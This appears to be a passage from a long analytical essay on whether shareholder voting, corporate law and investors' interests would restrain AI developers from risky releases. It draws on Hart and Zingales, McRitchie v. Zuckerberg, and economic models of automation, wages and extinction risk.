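Hart and Zingales would limit votes to matters where the company can do something that its shareholders can't easily do or undo for themselves. Usually the company has this advantage because it controls the technology that causes the harm, though market power or political influence may also provide it. American regulators, by contrast, have let companies exclude proposals about their "ordinary business". Walmart blocked a vote on selling automatic weapons on the ground that what it sells is ordinary business. Hart and Zingales complain that this rule removes the proposals that matter most. An AI developer could raise the same objection as Walmart to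 a proposal about when it releases a model.

### When voting beats selling or boycotting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting ("voice") with refusing to own a company's shares or buy its products ("exit"). It also changes the 2017 model, with large consequences. In the 2017 model each shareholder felt responsible for the damage in proportion to their holding, whereas in the new one each shareholder counts the full effect of a decision on everyone else, multiplied by λ.

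This makes small shareholders much more likely to vote for restraint. Hart and Zingales illustrate this with Costco, which sells chickens raised with antibiotics. Suppose stopping would cost the company 120 and reduce the risk of drug-resistant disease by an amount worth 180. If three people each own a third of Costco, each would lose 40 and everyone else would gain 100 (180 minus the other two owners' loss of 80). Each owner votes to stop if λ is above 40%. With a hundred equal owners, each loses only 1.2 and everyone else gains 61.2 overall, so a weight above 2% is enough. As holdings shrink further, the required weight approaches zero. The vote then gives the best result for society if most shareholders care about others even slightly, which is Broccardo and colleagues' main finding about voting.

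They apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have paid $19 million to incinerate a toxic chemical but instead polluted the Ohio River, at an estimated social cost of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company. Incineration would have cost them $3.8 million and benefited everyone else by $335 million, so they would have favoured it only if their λ was above about 1%. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American market would have lost 19 cents, so a λ of less than one billionth would have been enough. The comparison is hypothetical, since Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision. A large shareholder has more to lose when a company stops harming outsiders, which runs against the common view in corporate governance that large shareholders are good for a company because they monitor its managers.

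Selling the shares is much less effective. When investors who care about pollution shun a dirty company, the price dips and investors who don't care buy. In the model, if 30% of investors refuse to hold dirty companies, the value of those companies falls by only 30% of the cost of cleaning up, or $5.7 million of DuPont's $19 million, so many managers would keep polluting. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody with a λ below 4% would sell, and some companies would remain dirty unless everyone was above that level. Selling can even make things worse by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the damage. The same mathematics applies to consumer boycotts. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study that found no effect on South African share prices from a campaign to sell shares over apartheid. In another study, 24 of 90 consumer boycotts were judged at least partly successful.

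If most investors are entirely selfish, votes for restraint always fail, and a determined minority can achieve more through exit, by selling or boycotting. Each famous name that joins a boycott also makes news, which may change what other people care about. A boycott by employees may work better than one by customers if the employees' skills are hard to replace, as those of AI researchers often are. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power they had, though they used it to bring back their chief executive, not to slow the company down.

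Voting works because the result binds all shareholders. As with a tax, those who lose the vote also pay their part of the cost, so nobody can leave it to others. But someone must first pay to put the question on the ballot. If that cost $1 million in the DuPont case, the model implies that only investors with a λ above 0.3% would pay a fund to do it, a much higher weight than they would need to vote in favour.

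### Applying the argument to an AI catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by AI is a clear case of inseparable harm. Shareholders can donate towards cleaning beaches after an oil spill, but no donation could undo a global catastrophe. Friedman's defenders could answer that shareholders should use their dividends to fund university safety research beforehand. Such research might help, but the donors do not control the developer's models or decide when it releases them, and the developer may ignore the findings. Less extreme harms are easier to separate. For example, shareholders who regret the loss of jobs to automation can pay for retraining, though perhaps not on the necessary scale.

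The developer example shows that even slight concern for others could change an investor's vote. Suppose an investor has $500,000 spread evenly over the world share market, which the example valued at $150 trillion. If the developer skips its safety measure, her share of the $100 billion gain is about $333. The added 0.1% risk of disaster costs her portfolio $100 on average, so she is $233 better off, while the public expects to lose $80 billion. Under the 2022 formula, she votes against skipping the measure if her λ is above three billionths.

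A shareholder also has a selfish reason to want less systemic risk. The 2017 model assumes that the damage falls on other people, but the 2022 paper points out that some Costco shareholders may fear drug-resistant infections themselves. Shareholder welfare includes a shareholder's own safety, while the market value of a share reflects only what buyers will pay for future profits. Extinction would end those profits, so a one-in-30,000 chance of it should lower share prices by about 0.003%. Nobody would notice that drop, but a shareholder would care much more about the same chance of dying.

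Suppose our investor would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, which values her life at $10 million. If the disaster would kill everyone, her break-even probability for a $333 gain is about one in 30,000, compared with one in 300 when only her portfolio is counted. Including two children whose lives she values as highly as her own would lower it to one in 90,000. If the disaster would kill one person in ten, the figure for her alone would be about one in 3,300. None of these figures assumes that she cares about strangers.

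The founder with a 10% stake would die too, but he stands to gain far more than ordinary shareholders. If he values his life at $100 billion, his break-even probability falls only from 9% to about 5%. Even a founder who badly wants to live may therefore accept risks that ordinary shareholders would reject.

Concern for others can also favour speed. The example left out people who would benefit from better AI, such as patients waiting for a new drug. If skipping the safety measure brought customers an extra $200 billion, the public would expect a net gain of $120 billion at the 0.1% risk, and a shareholder who counted everyone's interests would vote to skip it. The shareholder-welfare argument supports restraint only when the danger outweighs the benefits to everyone, so people who disagree about the odds of disaster will disagree about how to vote.

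Hart and Zingales also raise a problem familiar to AI developers. If two companies sell the same product and one adopts a more expensive clean technology, that company may lose the whole market to a dirty rival that does more damage than it would have done itself. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its unilateral safety promises. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things if others would do them anyway, and leave the question open. Diversified shareholders can also vote for restraint at the rivals, as Gordon suggested for climate change. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, voting on every company at once gives the same result as voting on each in turn.

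### Objections

In a shareholder vote, someone with a thousand shares has a thousand votes and someone with none has no vote, although an AI catastrophe would kill both. In the model, the interests of people without shares count only as far as shareholders care about them. Broccardo and colleagues show that this can be enough to protect them, but only if voters are well diversified and most votes belong to people with some concern for others. This result fails when one person holds most of the votes, as they note of Zuckerberg at Facebook, so it would also fail at any AI developer whose founders can outvote everyone else. Whether wealth should carry this much weight in a decision that affects everyone is a separate moral question.

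Shareholders also disagree. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has argued that one advantage of giving shareholders the vote is that they rarely quarrel, because they all want profit. Once other goals count, some shareholders of Danco, which distributes an abortion pill in the United States, will think the company does great good and others will think it does great harm. With three or more options, majority voting can also produce contradictory results, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed. Hart and Zingales reply that countries hold elections despite Arrow's result. They conceded in 2017 that if shareholders' values differ enough, maximising market value might be the best practical compromise, though they saw no evidence that this was so. Almost nobody wants human extinction, so shareholders of AI developers may differ less about values than Danco's shareholders would. But they disagree about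 how likely disaster is, which a vote cannot settle.

Shareholders may know too little to judge what they are voting on. Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows the cost and the damage, but admit that in reality companies know much more than their investors and may not share that information fairly. The usual answer is for shareholders to delegate to a fund with a published policy. That works for carbon, which people can measure and price by the ton, but an AI fund would have no standard risk estimate to use, which is also a problem for systematic stewardship. Critics also fear that managers will be overwhelmed with proposals. Hart and Zingales respond by citing Tallarita's count of 2,410 social and environmental proposals at S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2019, or about one per company every two years.

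A harder problem is that nobody has tested the model at the scale of a catastrophe. With harm this large, the two versions of the formula give very different results. Under the 2022 version, an investor with a λ of three billionths would reject the 0.1% risk. Under the 2017 version, shareholders feel responsible only in proportion to their holdings, so the same investor would weigh the developer's $100 billion gain against $180 billion of expected harm and reject the risk only with a λ above 56%. Hart and Zingales chose the older version because otherwise concern for others would outweigh profit for any small shareholder. Later, with Broccardo, they dropped it because they considered it ad hoc.

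In experiments with small stakes, many people give up some return for a social benefit. These experiments cannot show whether someone who would forgo $20 to prevent $1,000 of harm would also forgo $233 to prevent $80 billion of harm, or whether the greater harm would make any difference to them. Broccardo and colleagues cite experimental evidence that concern for others may not rise in proportion to the harm. If it levels off, altruism will restrain AI developers much less than the 2022 formula suggests. The argument from shareholders' own safety avoids this problem because it relies on the value people put on their own lives, which economists can estimate from the wages people demand for dangerous work. It still requires shareholders to believe that the danger is real and to have votes that can affect the outcome.

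## The case for running each company for its own value

Universal-owner theorists and Hart and Zingales all want companies to look beyond their own profits, but American company law mostly takes a narrower view. Under the single-firm rule, directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company and ignore whatever else those shareholders own. Delaware's courts tell directors to raise the company's value over the long term and let them choose the time frame, so the rule doesn't require them to chase short-term gains in the share price. The rule also leaves open whether companies should serve only shareholders. Some states, such as Pennsylvania, let directors consider employees and creditors too, but Kahan and Rock (2023) point out in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* that this means the company's own employees and creditors.

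### A goal that all shareholders share

The shareholders of a large company have different interests. One may also own shares in its competitors, another may have lent it money, and a third may work there and have most of their savings in its stock. As shareholders, they all gain if the company becomes more valuable, so they can judge its directors by that standard. Directors who instead had to raise the value of shareholders' portfolios would have to decide whose portfolios to serve and estimate how each decision affected thousands of other companies. They could defend almost any decision, including a self-serving one, by claiming that it brought benefits elsewhere in the economy.

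The rule also protects small shareholders from large ones. Kahan and Rock cite an 1877 case from Georgia in which a majority shareholder tried to turn a company's toll bridge into a free one. The majority shareholder would have gained, but the other shareholders would have lost their income from the bridge, so the court blocked the plan. Index funds that made an oil company leave oil in the ground to protect their other holdings would harm its remaining shareholders in a similar way. The one exception is a solvent subsidiary wholly owned by its parent, which directors should run for the parent because there are no other shareholders to hurt. Once outsiders own some of the shares, the directors must serve the subsidiary itself.

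Delaware's courts have said that shareholders may vote in their own interest, but those who control a company take on duties to the others, much as directors do. Kahan and Rock conclude that universal owners face more legal risk the more effectively they act together to constrain companies. The two expect funds to present every demand as good for the company it targets, which rules out demands that plainly aren't.

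They also doubt that sacrificing one company's profit would help the rest of a portfolio much. They cite a study that found other oil producers would replace about half of any cut in output. In Condon's example, BlackRock would then avoid only about $4.9 billion of climate damage and end up $1.4 billion worse off. Exxon could also meet an emissions target by selling wells to another company, which would reduce Exxon's emissions but not the world's.

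Kahan and Rock do see a use for pressure that costs the company nothing. If Exxon could cut emissions by 4% without losing profit, BlackRock's other holdings might gain $970 million. BlackRock could push for the cut without predicting how competitors would respond or knowing the size of the benefit. But measures that cost companies nothing can't solve a large problem.

Defenders of the rule accept that companies harm outsiders, but think legislatures should deal with those harms. A tax or safety law binds every company in a country at once, including private ones that no index fund owns, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless domestic competitor. Citizens also have one vote each, unlike shareholders, whose votes usually depend on how many shares they own.

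### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

The suit that Alexander defended tested the rule in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors, its officers and Mark Zuckerberg in 2022. Meta earned $39.3 billion in 2021, almost entirely from advertising, so its profit depends on people spending time on its platforms. McRitchie relied on press reports of internal documents that a whistleblower had released. According to these reports, Meta's research found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, but the company did nothing because young users were vital to its revenue. According to another report, a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased the spread of misinformation, and Zuckerberg refused fixes that would have reduced use of the site. Meta cited $5 billion of spending on safety,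 while it spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares.

McRitchie claimed that this conduct had made the rest of the economy, and therefore most of Meta's shareholders, poorer. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. He argued that because directors owe duties to shareholders, and most shareholders are diversified, the directors had to consider the whole economy.

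McRitchie also alleged a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta, worth about $67.6 billion, but had a majority of the votes. Directors who were not employees had to own at least $750,000 of Meta shares. Courts normally apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed was the company's interest. If the decision-makers are conflicted, they lose that presumption and must prove that their actions were entirely fair. Under McRitchie's theory, owning a lot of Meta was itself a conflict, so its directors would have had to show in court that their business did not harm the economy. As a first step, he proposed applying the theory only to companies with an outsized effect on the economy.

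Vice Chancellor Laster, one of the court's judges, dismissed *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al* on 30 April 2024 (Laster, 2024). He had to assume at this stage that the facts alleged were true, so the ruling does not decide whether Meta harmed anyone. He rejected some of Meta's defences, including its objection that the complaint did not show that world output had fallen, because McRitchie's claim was that output would have been higher if Meta had behaved differently. Laster accepted that McRitchie would have had a case if directors owed duties to diversified investors, so the outcome depended on whether they did.

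No Delaware court had directly answered this question, which Meta's law firm, Orrick, called a matter of first impression in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024). Laster thought courts had never stated the single-firm rule because it was too basic to need saying, writing that "Fish don't talk about water." He inferred the rule from earlier cases that would have come out differently, or raised different questions, without it.

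In the 1980s, the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favoured a buyer who promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had recently issued to its shareholders. Many noteholders were probably still shareholders, but Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors could not consider that benefit when choosing a buyer. In another case, a company's majority owners dismissed its chief executive, who owned 15% of it. The court held that their duties to him as a shareholder did not protect his job.

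Takeovers provided more evidence. An investor with equal stakes in the buyer and the target has little reason to care about the price, because a gain on one stake is a loss on the other. Yet Delaware's courts have spent decades examining whether sellers received a good enough price, without asking whether they also owned the buyer. When Tesla bought SolarCity, the courts did not consider whether Tesla's other shareholders held SolarCity shares too. McRitchie wanted courts to treat a director's large shareholding as a conflict, but they treat it as a reason for trust, because it gives the director a stake in doing the job well.

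Laster had no power to overturn Supreme Court precedent, and he also found the case for changing the law weak. Most of the scholars McRitchie cited had written about how investors should vote, not about directors' duties. Booth, whom McRitchie also cited, had concluded in favour of the single-firm rule. Laster quoted another article by Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who wrote *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*. In it they warn of a "dark side" to running companies for portfolios, such as the softer competition that common ownership can bring. They also ask why people who can't agree on a solution as citizens would do any better as shareholders.

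Laster considered externalities McRitchie's strongest argument, but thought that company law was the wrong tool for dealing with them. Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules could register in another state. Its law does support regulation by treating directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal to the company, even if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Laster also thought McRitchie had caricatured the single-firm rule. Under that rule, directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not keep its value.

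He then described three provisions that founders could put in a company's charter, its founding document, if they agreed with McRitchie:

- A purpose clause could limit the company to business that benefits diversified investors and does not profit at the economy's expense. Shareholders could ask a court to void anything outside that purpose.
- A clause could allow the company and its directors to use their powers only for the welfare of diversified investors.
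- A clause could say that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors. Delaware already allows something similar for public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects.

Laster expected that if investors valued such terms, founders who chose them would raise money more cheaply. But the founders who would gain most from a reckless strategy have the least reason to adopt these terms. At a company like Meta, one man could also use his votes to block any later attempt to add them.

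### What the law allows without requiring

In his 2023 reply to Kahan and Rock, Gordon disputes the claim that Delaware follows a pure single-firm rule, pointing to what its courts let controlling shareholders do. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a parent company that wanted cash for oil exploration made its subsidiary pay dividends that left the subsidiary short of cash for its own projects. The court allowed it because every shareholder received the same dividend per share. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), a family that controlled Katy Industries refused to sell to a rival bidder who was offering the other shareholders more than the family had offered. The court held that the family had no duty to sell. Gordon asks why boards that can accommodate a controlling family can't also accommodate a diversified majority.

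One weakness of the comparison is that Sinclair's minority shareholders received their share of the cash, whereas an oil company's undiversified shareholders would get nothing for the oil left in the ground. They would be more like the small shareholders in the toll bridge.

Gordon's argument from practice is stronger. Boards already make choices that suit portfolios better than they suit some individual companies. Large funds press nearly all companies to put every director up for election each year, because one policy is cheaper to run than hundreds of tailored ones. Yet there is evidence that some companies do better when directors serve staggered terms. Share prices also reflect the preferences of diversified investors, who don't demand a higher return for risks they can diversify away. A board that tries to maximise the company's share price is therefore already acting for these investors,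 and may take risks that endanger an employee with all their savings in the company.

Gordon also returns to his example of a bank whose failure would damage the whole economy. He thinks that if investors replaced its board with directors who promised to take fewer risks, the business judgment rule would protect the new directors, and their legitimacy would come from the shareholders who elected them and could vote them out.

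After the Meta ruling, he returned to the question in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He agrees that courts cannot make directors serve diversified investors but objects to the ruling's suggestion that directors may never do so. He also rejects the idea that a controller's large shareholding removes the conflict with other shareholders, since controllers routinely run companies with their other interests in mind.

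The remaining disagreement is narrow. Laster thinks directors may consider outside interests only as a means to the company's long-term value, while Gordon thinks they may avoid an externality simply because they judge that the company should not cause it. A board that plausibly explained its restraint as good for the company in the long run would probably be safe on either view. The difference would matter if a board openly said it was making the company less valuable to protect shareholders' other investments.

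In *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, Rose (2024) asks whether diversified investors would want their fund managers to press for such sacrifices. She considers an investor who cares only about money, because almost all investors share that interest. Such an investor would want this pressure only if it raised the value of the portfolio after fees and other costs and did more good than alternatives such as lobbying for better laws or reducing companies' influence on politics.

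Rose doubts that these conditions usually hold. Company managers don't always do what shareholders ask, and fund managers have interests of their own. Fund managers may also know too little to choose the right intervention, and markets change in response to interventions. She concludes that financially motivated investors would not generally want fund managers to dictate how companies operate. These investors might support making companies disclose the harm they do to others, mainly because customers, unions, regulators and legislators could act on the information. Her conclusion leaves open whether shareholders who care about strangers, or about their own survival, would want more.

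### Directors of an AI developer

In the earlier example of a developer that could skip a safety measure, the break-even probability of disaster was about 9% for the company itself and 0.33% for the whole share market. Taken literally, the rule of running each company for its own value supports restraint only when disaster is fairly likely.

Directors have more freedom than this calculation suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely examine such calculations. A board may also decide that a serious accident short of disaster would lose the company its customers' trust or bring harsh regulation. Gordon argues that an oil company's directors could cut emissions now to help prevent a climate catastrophe that would devastate their company. The argument is more convincing for an AI developer, whose own system might cause the disaster. It weakens if the directors believe that a competitor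 would soon release an equally dangerous system.

The rule offers less protection against harm that the developer would survive. Suppose criminals use its model to attack hospitals, and the law does not hold the developer responsible. Its directors could count the damage only through its effects on the company's reputation, sales and future regulation. A charter can require directors to consider more than this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people its conduct materially affects, even when harming them would not reduce profits. But a duty to balance these interests does not fix how much weight each one gets.

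Investors may also be able to restrain a developer by contract. In a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis, the Court of Chancery ruled that agreements shifting control from the board to a shareholder conflicted with Delaware law. The legislature then changed the law to allow them. An outside investor might use such an agreement to get a veto over dangerous releases, although a founder could also use one to keep control.

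The view that legislatures should deal with externalities is hardest to defend for catastrophic risk. Lawmakers often act only after they have seen the damage, as they did with banks after 2008, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the law. If lawmakers required safety tests in advance, directors who knowingly skipped them would breach their duty of loyalty as well as the regulation. Such a law would also reduce the problem of substitution, at least among the developers it covers. A universal owner may therefore do better to lobby for better laws, Rose's alternative, than to ask one developer to slow down, and Laster's reasoning leaves investors free to lobby.

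## The case that investors gain from fast automation

An investor who owns a slice of every company shares in the damage AI does to those companies, but also in the money it saves them. If AI systems can do work that companies now pay people to do, wage bills fall and profits rise across the market. On this view, a broadly diversified pension fund should want AI developers to hurry.

### From wages to profits

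A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software and the companies that hold them. In rich countries capital has received between 20% and 40% of income, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. They explain that capital and labour have needed each other. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become scarcer and better paid. If robots could swing hammers by themselves, owners could keep adding robots without sharply lowering what each one earns. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100% as a result.

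Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. The simulations start with labour receiving 66% of income and vary how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. When this takes twenty years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. A worker then earns no more than the machine that could do the same job, while output grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once owners have built enough capital to make workers scarce again. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. Investors who hope to gain at workers' expense therefore have a particular interest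 in fast automation.

Slower or less complete automation can benefit both investors and workers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income only if companies can readily substitute AI for people, and even then wages can rise. In its calibration, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so workers receive a smaller share of a larger total. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average American wages, though it might cut pay in some industries and widen inequality.

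American data loosely fit the case that investors gain from fast automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* reports that labour's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites official figures showing a share of 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, while hourly pay fell 0.5% after inflation. But most of the decline in labour's share came before companies could buy useful AI, and only 18% of firms were using AI in a government survey in the winter of 2025–26. One quarter's figures cannot show how much of the recent fall is due to AI.

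### Adding automation to the example

The earlier example of a developer that skips a safety measure included only the developer's own gain of $100 billion. Suppose that skipping it also speeds up automation across the economy and raises world share values by 2%, or $3 trillion. Speeding up automation by one year could produce a gain of that size. If companies pay shareholders 4% of their value each year, and automation would permanently raise those payments by half, then getting the increase a year sooner is worth one extra payment of 2% of their value.

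The owner of the whole market now gains $3.1 trillion if all goes well, and in a disaster forgoes that gain and loses $30 trillion. The break-even probability of disaster rises from 0.33% to 3.1/33.1, or about 9.4%, slightly above the founder's 9.1%. At an added risk of 1%, the expected result for an investor with 1% of the market changes from a loss of $2 billion to a gain of about $28 billion.

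The effect on the public depends on where the $3 trillion comes from. If it comes entirely from wages, workers lose what shareholders gain and the public's break-even stays near 0.06%. If it is all new output and nobody's wages fall, the public's break-even rises to about 1.7%.

| Whose interests | Original example | Shares rise 2%, all from wages | Shares rise 2%, all from new output |
|---|---|---|---|
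| All of the developer's shares, nothing else | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| The whole share market | 0.33% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| The whole share market except the developer | 0 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| The public, inside and outside the market | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1.7% |

The change is greatest for investors with no stake in the developer, who previously had no reason to accept any risk. If diversified investors gain from fast automation, they want almost the same thing as reckless founders, contrary to what the universal-owner argument assumed, and workers and people without shares need protection from both.

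The result depends on how much time the developer saves and how large the disaster is. If skipping the measure brings automation forward by a month instead of a year, share values rise by about $250 billion and the whole-market break-even is only 1.2%. The gain could be smaller still if a careful rival would have released an equally capable system a few weeks later. If the disaster destroyed the entire share market instead of a fifth of it, the investor's break-even would be about 2%, even with a full year saved.

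The example also assumes that faster automation brings more danger, which may not be true of every kind of automation. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI capacity that can be diverted from useful work. In the model, automating more tasks makes useful work more rewarding, so less capacity is diverted and the probability of a loss shared by everyone falls. Adding more AI capacity afterwards can cancel this improvement. An investor who believed this model might favour using AI for more tasks but oppose a rapid expansion of AI capacity.

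### Jones on growth and extinction

The calculation in dollars leaves out the value of people's own lives and the falling value of extra money as people get richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones includes both in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which asks how long people should keep using an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

One more year of AI use brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. People should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth.

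How long it takes to reach that point depends on a number economists call γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
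|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a fifty-five-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, American income per person has risen about eighteen-fold since 1870. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the table should use the AI, because 10% growth isn't worth the risk even in the first year.

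In a second version, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI, and consumption then grows at 10% a year permanently instead of 2%. They should accept a risk of up to 35% if γ is close to 1, 4.9% if it is 2, and 1.9% if it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how much people can benefit from consuming more. Living longer has no such limit. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk would be 29% with a γ of 2 and 26.5% with a γ of 3. Shareholders who hope AI will extend their lives therefore have a much better reason for haste than those who hope only to be richer.

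Jones made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. He points out that it may be best to delay using the AI until people can make it safer. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than he calculates.

Jones's reasoning counts against the claim that investors should want speed, because rich people, who own most shares, gain least from more money. With γ at 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes $20,000 a year would accept up to a 4% annual risk of extinction for 10% growth, while someone who consumes $200,000 would accept only 0.3%. But Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If automation lowers wages, the poorer person, who has more reason to accept the risk, may not share in the growth.

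The same formula changes the result of the extended example. Suppose an investor lives entirely off shares, so that a 2% rise in their value means 2% more to spend each year. An investor with average consumption should accept an added extinction risk of about 0.33% (2% divided by six), and one who spends $200,000 a year should accept about 0.06%. An investor who counted only the portfolio would accept 2%. The prospect of higher profits makes investors who value their own lives more willing to take risks, but much less willing than if they considered only their finances.

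### Who owns the shares

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, estimates every quarter how wealth is divided. It combines national totals with a detailed household survey that it runs every three years, and projects the results forward between surveys (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*).

In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of households held 50.2% of all shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The Federal Reserve estimates that their holdings were worth $28.3 trillion, which implies a total of about $56 trillion. The table divides this total among roughly 134 million American households. The last column gives each group's average gain if share values rise by 2%, as in the extended example.

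| Households by wealth | Share of the total | Average holding | Gain from a 2% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.2% | $21 million | $420,000 |
| Next 9% | about 37% | $1.7 million | $34,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $122,000 | $2,400 |
| Poorer half | 1.1% | $9,000 | $190 |

The richest tenth would thus collect about 87% of the gain. Ownership is also becoming slightly more concentrated. According to the Federal Reserve, the share of the middle group, between the 50th and 90th percentiles, had slipped to 11.4% by the second quarter of 2026, while the poorer half still had 1.1% in the first quarter. The same data show that the value of shares held by the 9% just below the richest 1% rose by 27% in the year to the second quarter, from $18.9 trillion to $24.0 trillion.

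These figures overstate how concentrated ownership is, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace retirement accounts separately. But wealthy households also hold a disproportionate share of the money in those accounts. In early 2026, the 0.9% of households just below the richest 0.1% held 10.6% of it, according to the Federal Reserve. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares of any kind in 2022. The poorer half of households hold about half of their wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house will gain much value from automation, since houses play no part in making computers, robots or energy.

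Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). This average leaves out most of the variation between households, so an index fund manager can infer little from it about how many of the fund's investors would gain overall if profits rose at the expense of pay.

### Savers who are also workers

Most people with a pension fund are still earning a wage, so they benefit only if their shares gain more than they lose in pay. If the $3 trillion rise in share values comes entirely from wages, then at the 4% rate used above, workers lose $120 billion a year indefinitely. If the world's wage bill is $60 trillion, the average worker loses 0.2% of their pay.

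A worker who earns $80,000 and will retire in 25 years loses $160 a year, which is worth about $2,500 today at a 4% discount rate. A 2% rise in share prices would make up for this if she owned $125,000 in shares. The average household in the middle group, with $122,000, would roughly break even, before counting retirement accounts. A household in the poorer half that earns $50,000 would lose about $1,560 in pay and gain $190 on its shares. A worker with 25 years left comes out ahead only if her shares are worth more than about one and a half times her annual pay. With ten years left, she needs about 0.8 times her annual pay. Retired savers with no wages gain however few shares they own.

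A 0.2% fall in average pay is unlikely to be spread evenly, and could instead mean that one worker in 500 permanently loses paid work. A worker who loses an $80,000 job 25 years before retirement loses pay with a present value of $1.25 million. Even if share prices tripled, she would need to have owned $625,000 in shares before the rise to cover that loss.

Workers also have more to lose in a disaster. Suppose our worker has $250,000 in shares, so that faster automation leaves her $2,500 better off overall. A disaster that destroyed a fifth of both her shares and her future pay would cost her $300,000. Her break-even probability of disaster is about 0.8%, compared with about 9% for a retired person with the same shares and no wages. Most of her wealth is future pay, which a share index doesn't include.

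Some people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board models this strategy in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In the paper's baseline, a sudden leap in AI raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but a typical household's consumption falls by 25% because the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Shares in listed AI companies do well in that event, but they make up for only part of the loss because households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

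Chen's model also produces a case against fast AI development that does not depend on catastrophe. In his example, a very risk-averse household (γ = 10) has a 70% chance of benefiting from any leap in AI, but would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI development because it cannot insure against the bad outcome. If it could buy a stake in all AI companies, it would let development go ahead. Chen used AI agents to write almost the whole paper, and he warns in the preface that the general version of this result is wrong unless the possibility of extinction is left out. The example is therefore better evidence about lost income than about extinction.

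### Whether investors would keep the gains

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher profits. Trammell and Patel imagine a desert whose oases belong to a few people. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if all of them dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. The same could happen with AI as long as some important work still needs people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, adding 10% to the stock of AI capital cuts the return on each unit by about 4.7%. AI owners' total income rises, but those who bought earlier units earn less on them. Competition from nearly equal models may push down developers' prices, and the companies that buy AI may pass their savings on to customers. Shareholders would then gain mainly as consumers.

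This reply becomes weaker as automation becomes complete. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines no longer need workers alongside them, extra robots stay useful however many there already are, so owners collect most of the income. Even then, owners may not all gain equally. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and usually only large investors can buy into them. Index funds could miss the fastest growth, although listed companies such as Microsoft own parts of some private ones, and successful start-ups may eventually list their shares. Trammell and Patel add that share prices might fall even as dividends rise. One possible reason is that people who expect to be much richer want to spend now, and will save only if investments pay a higher return.

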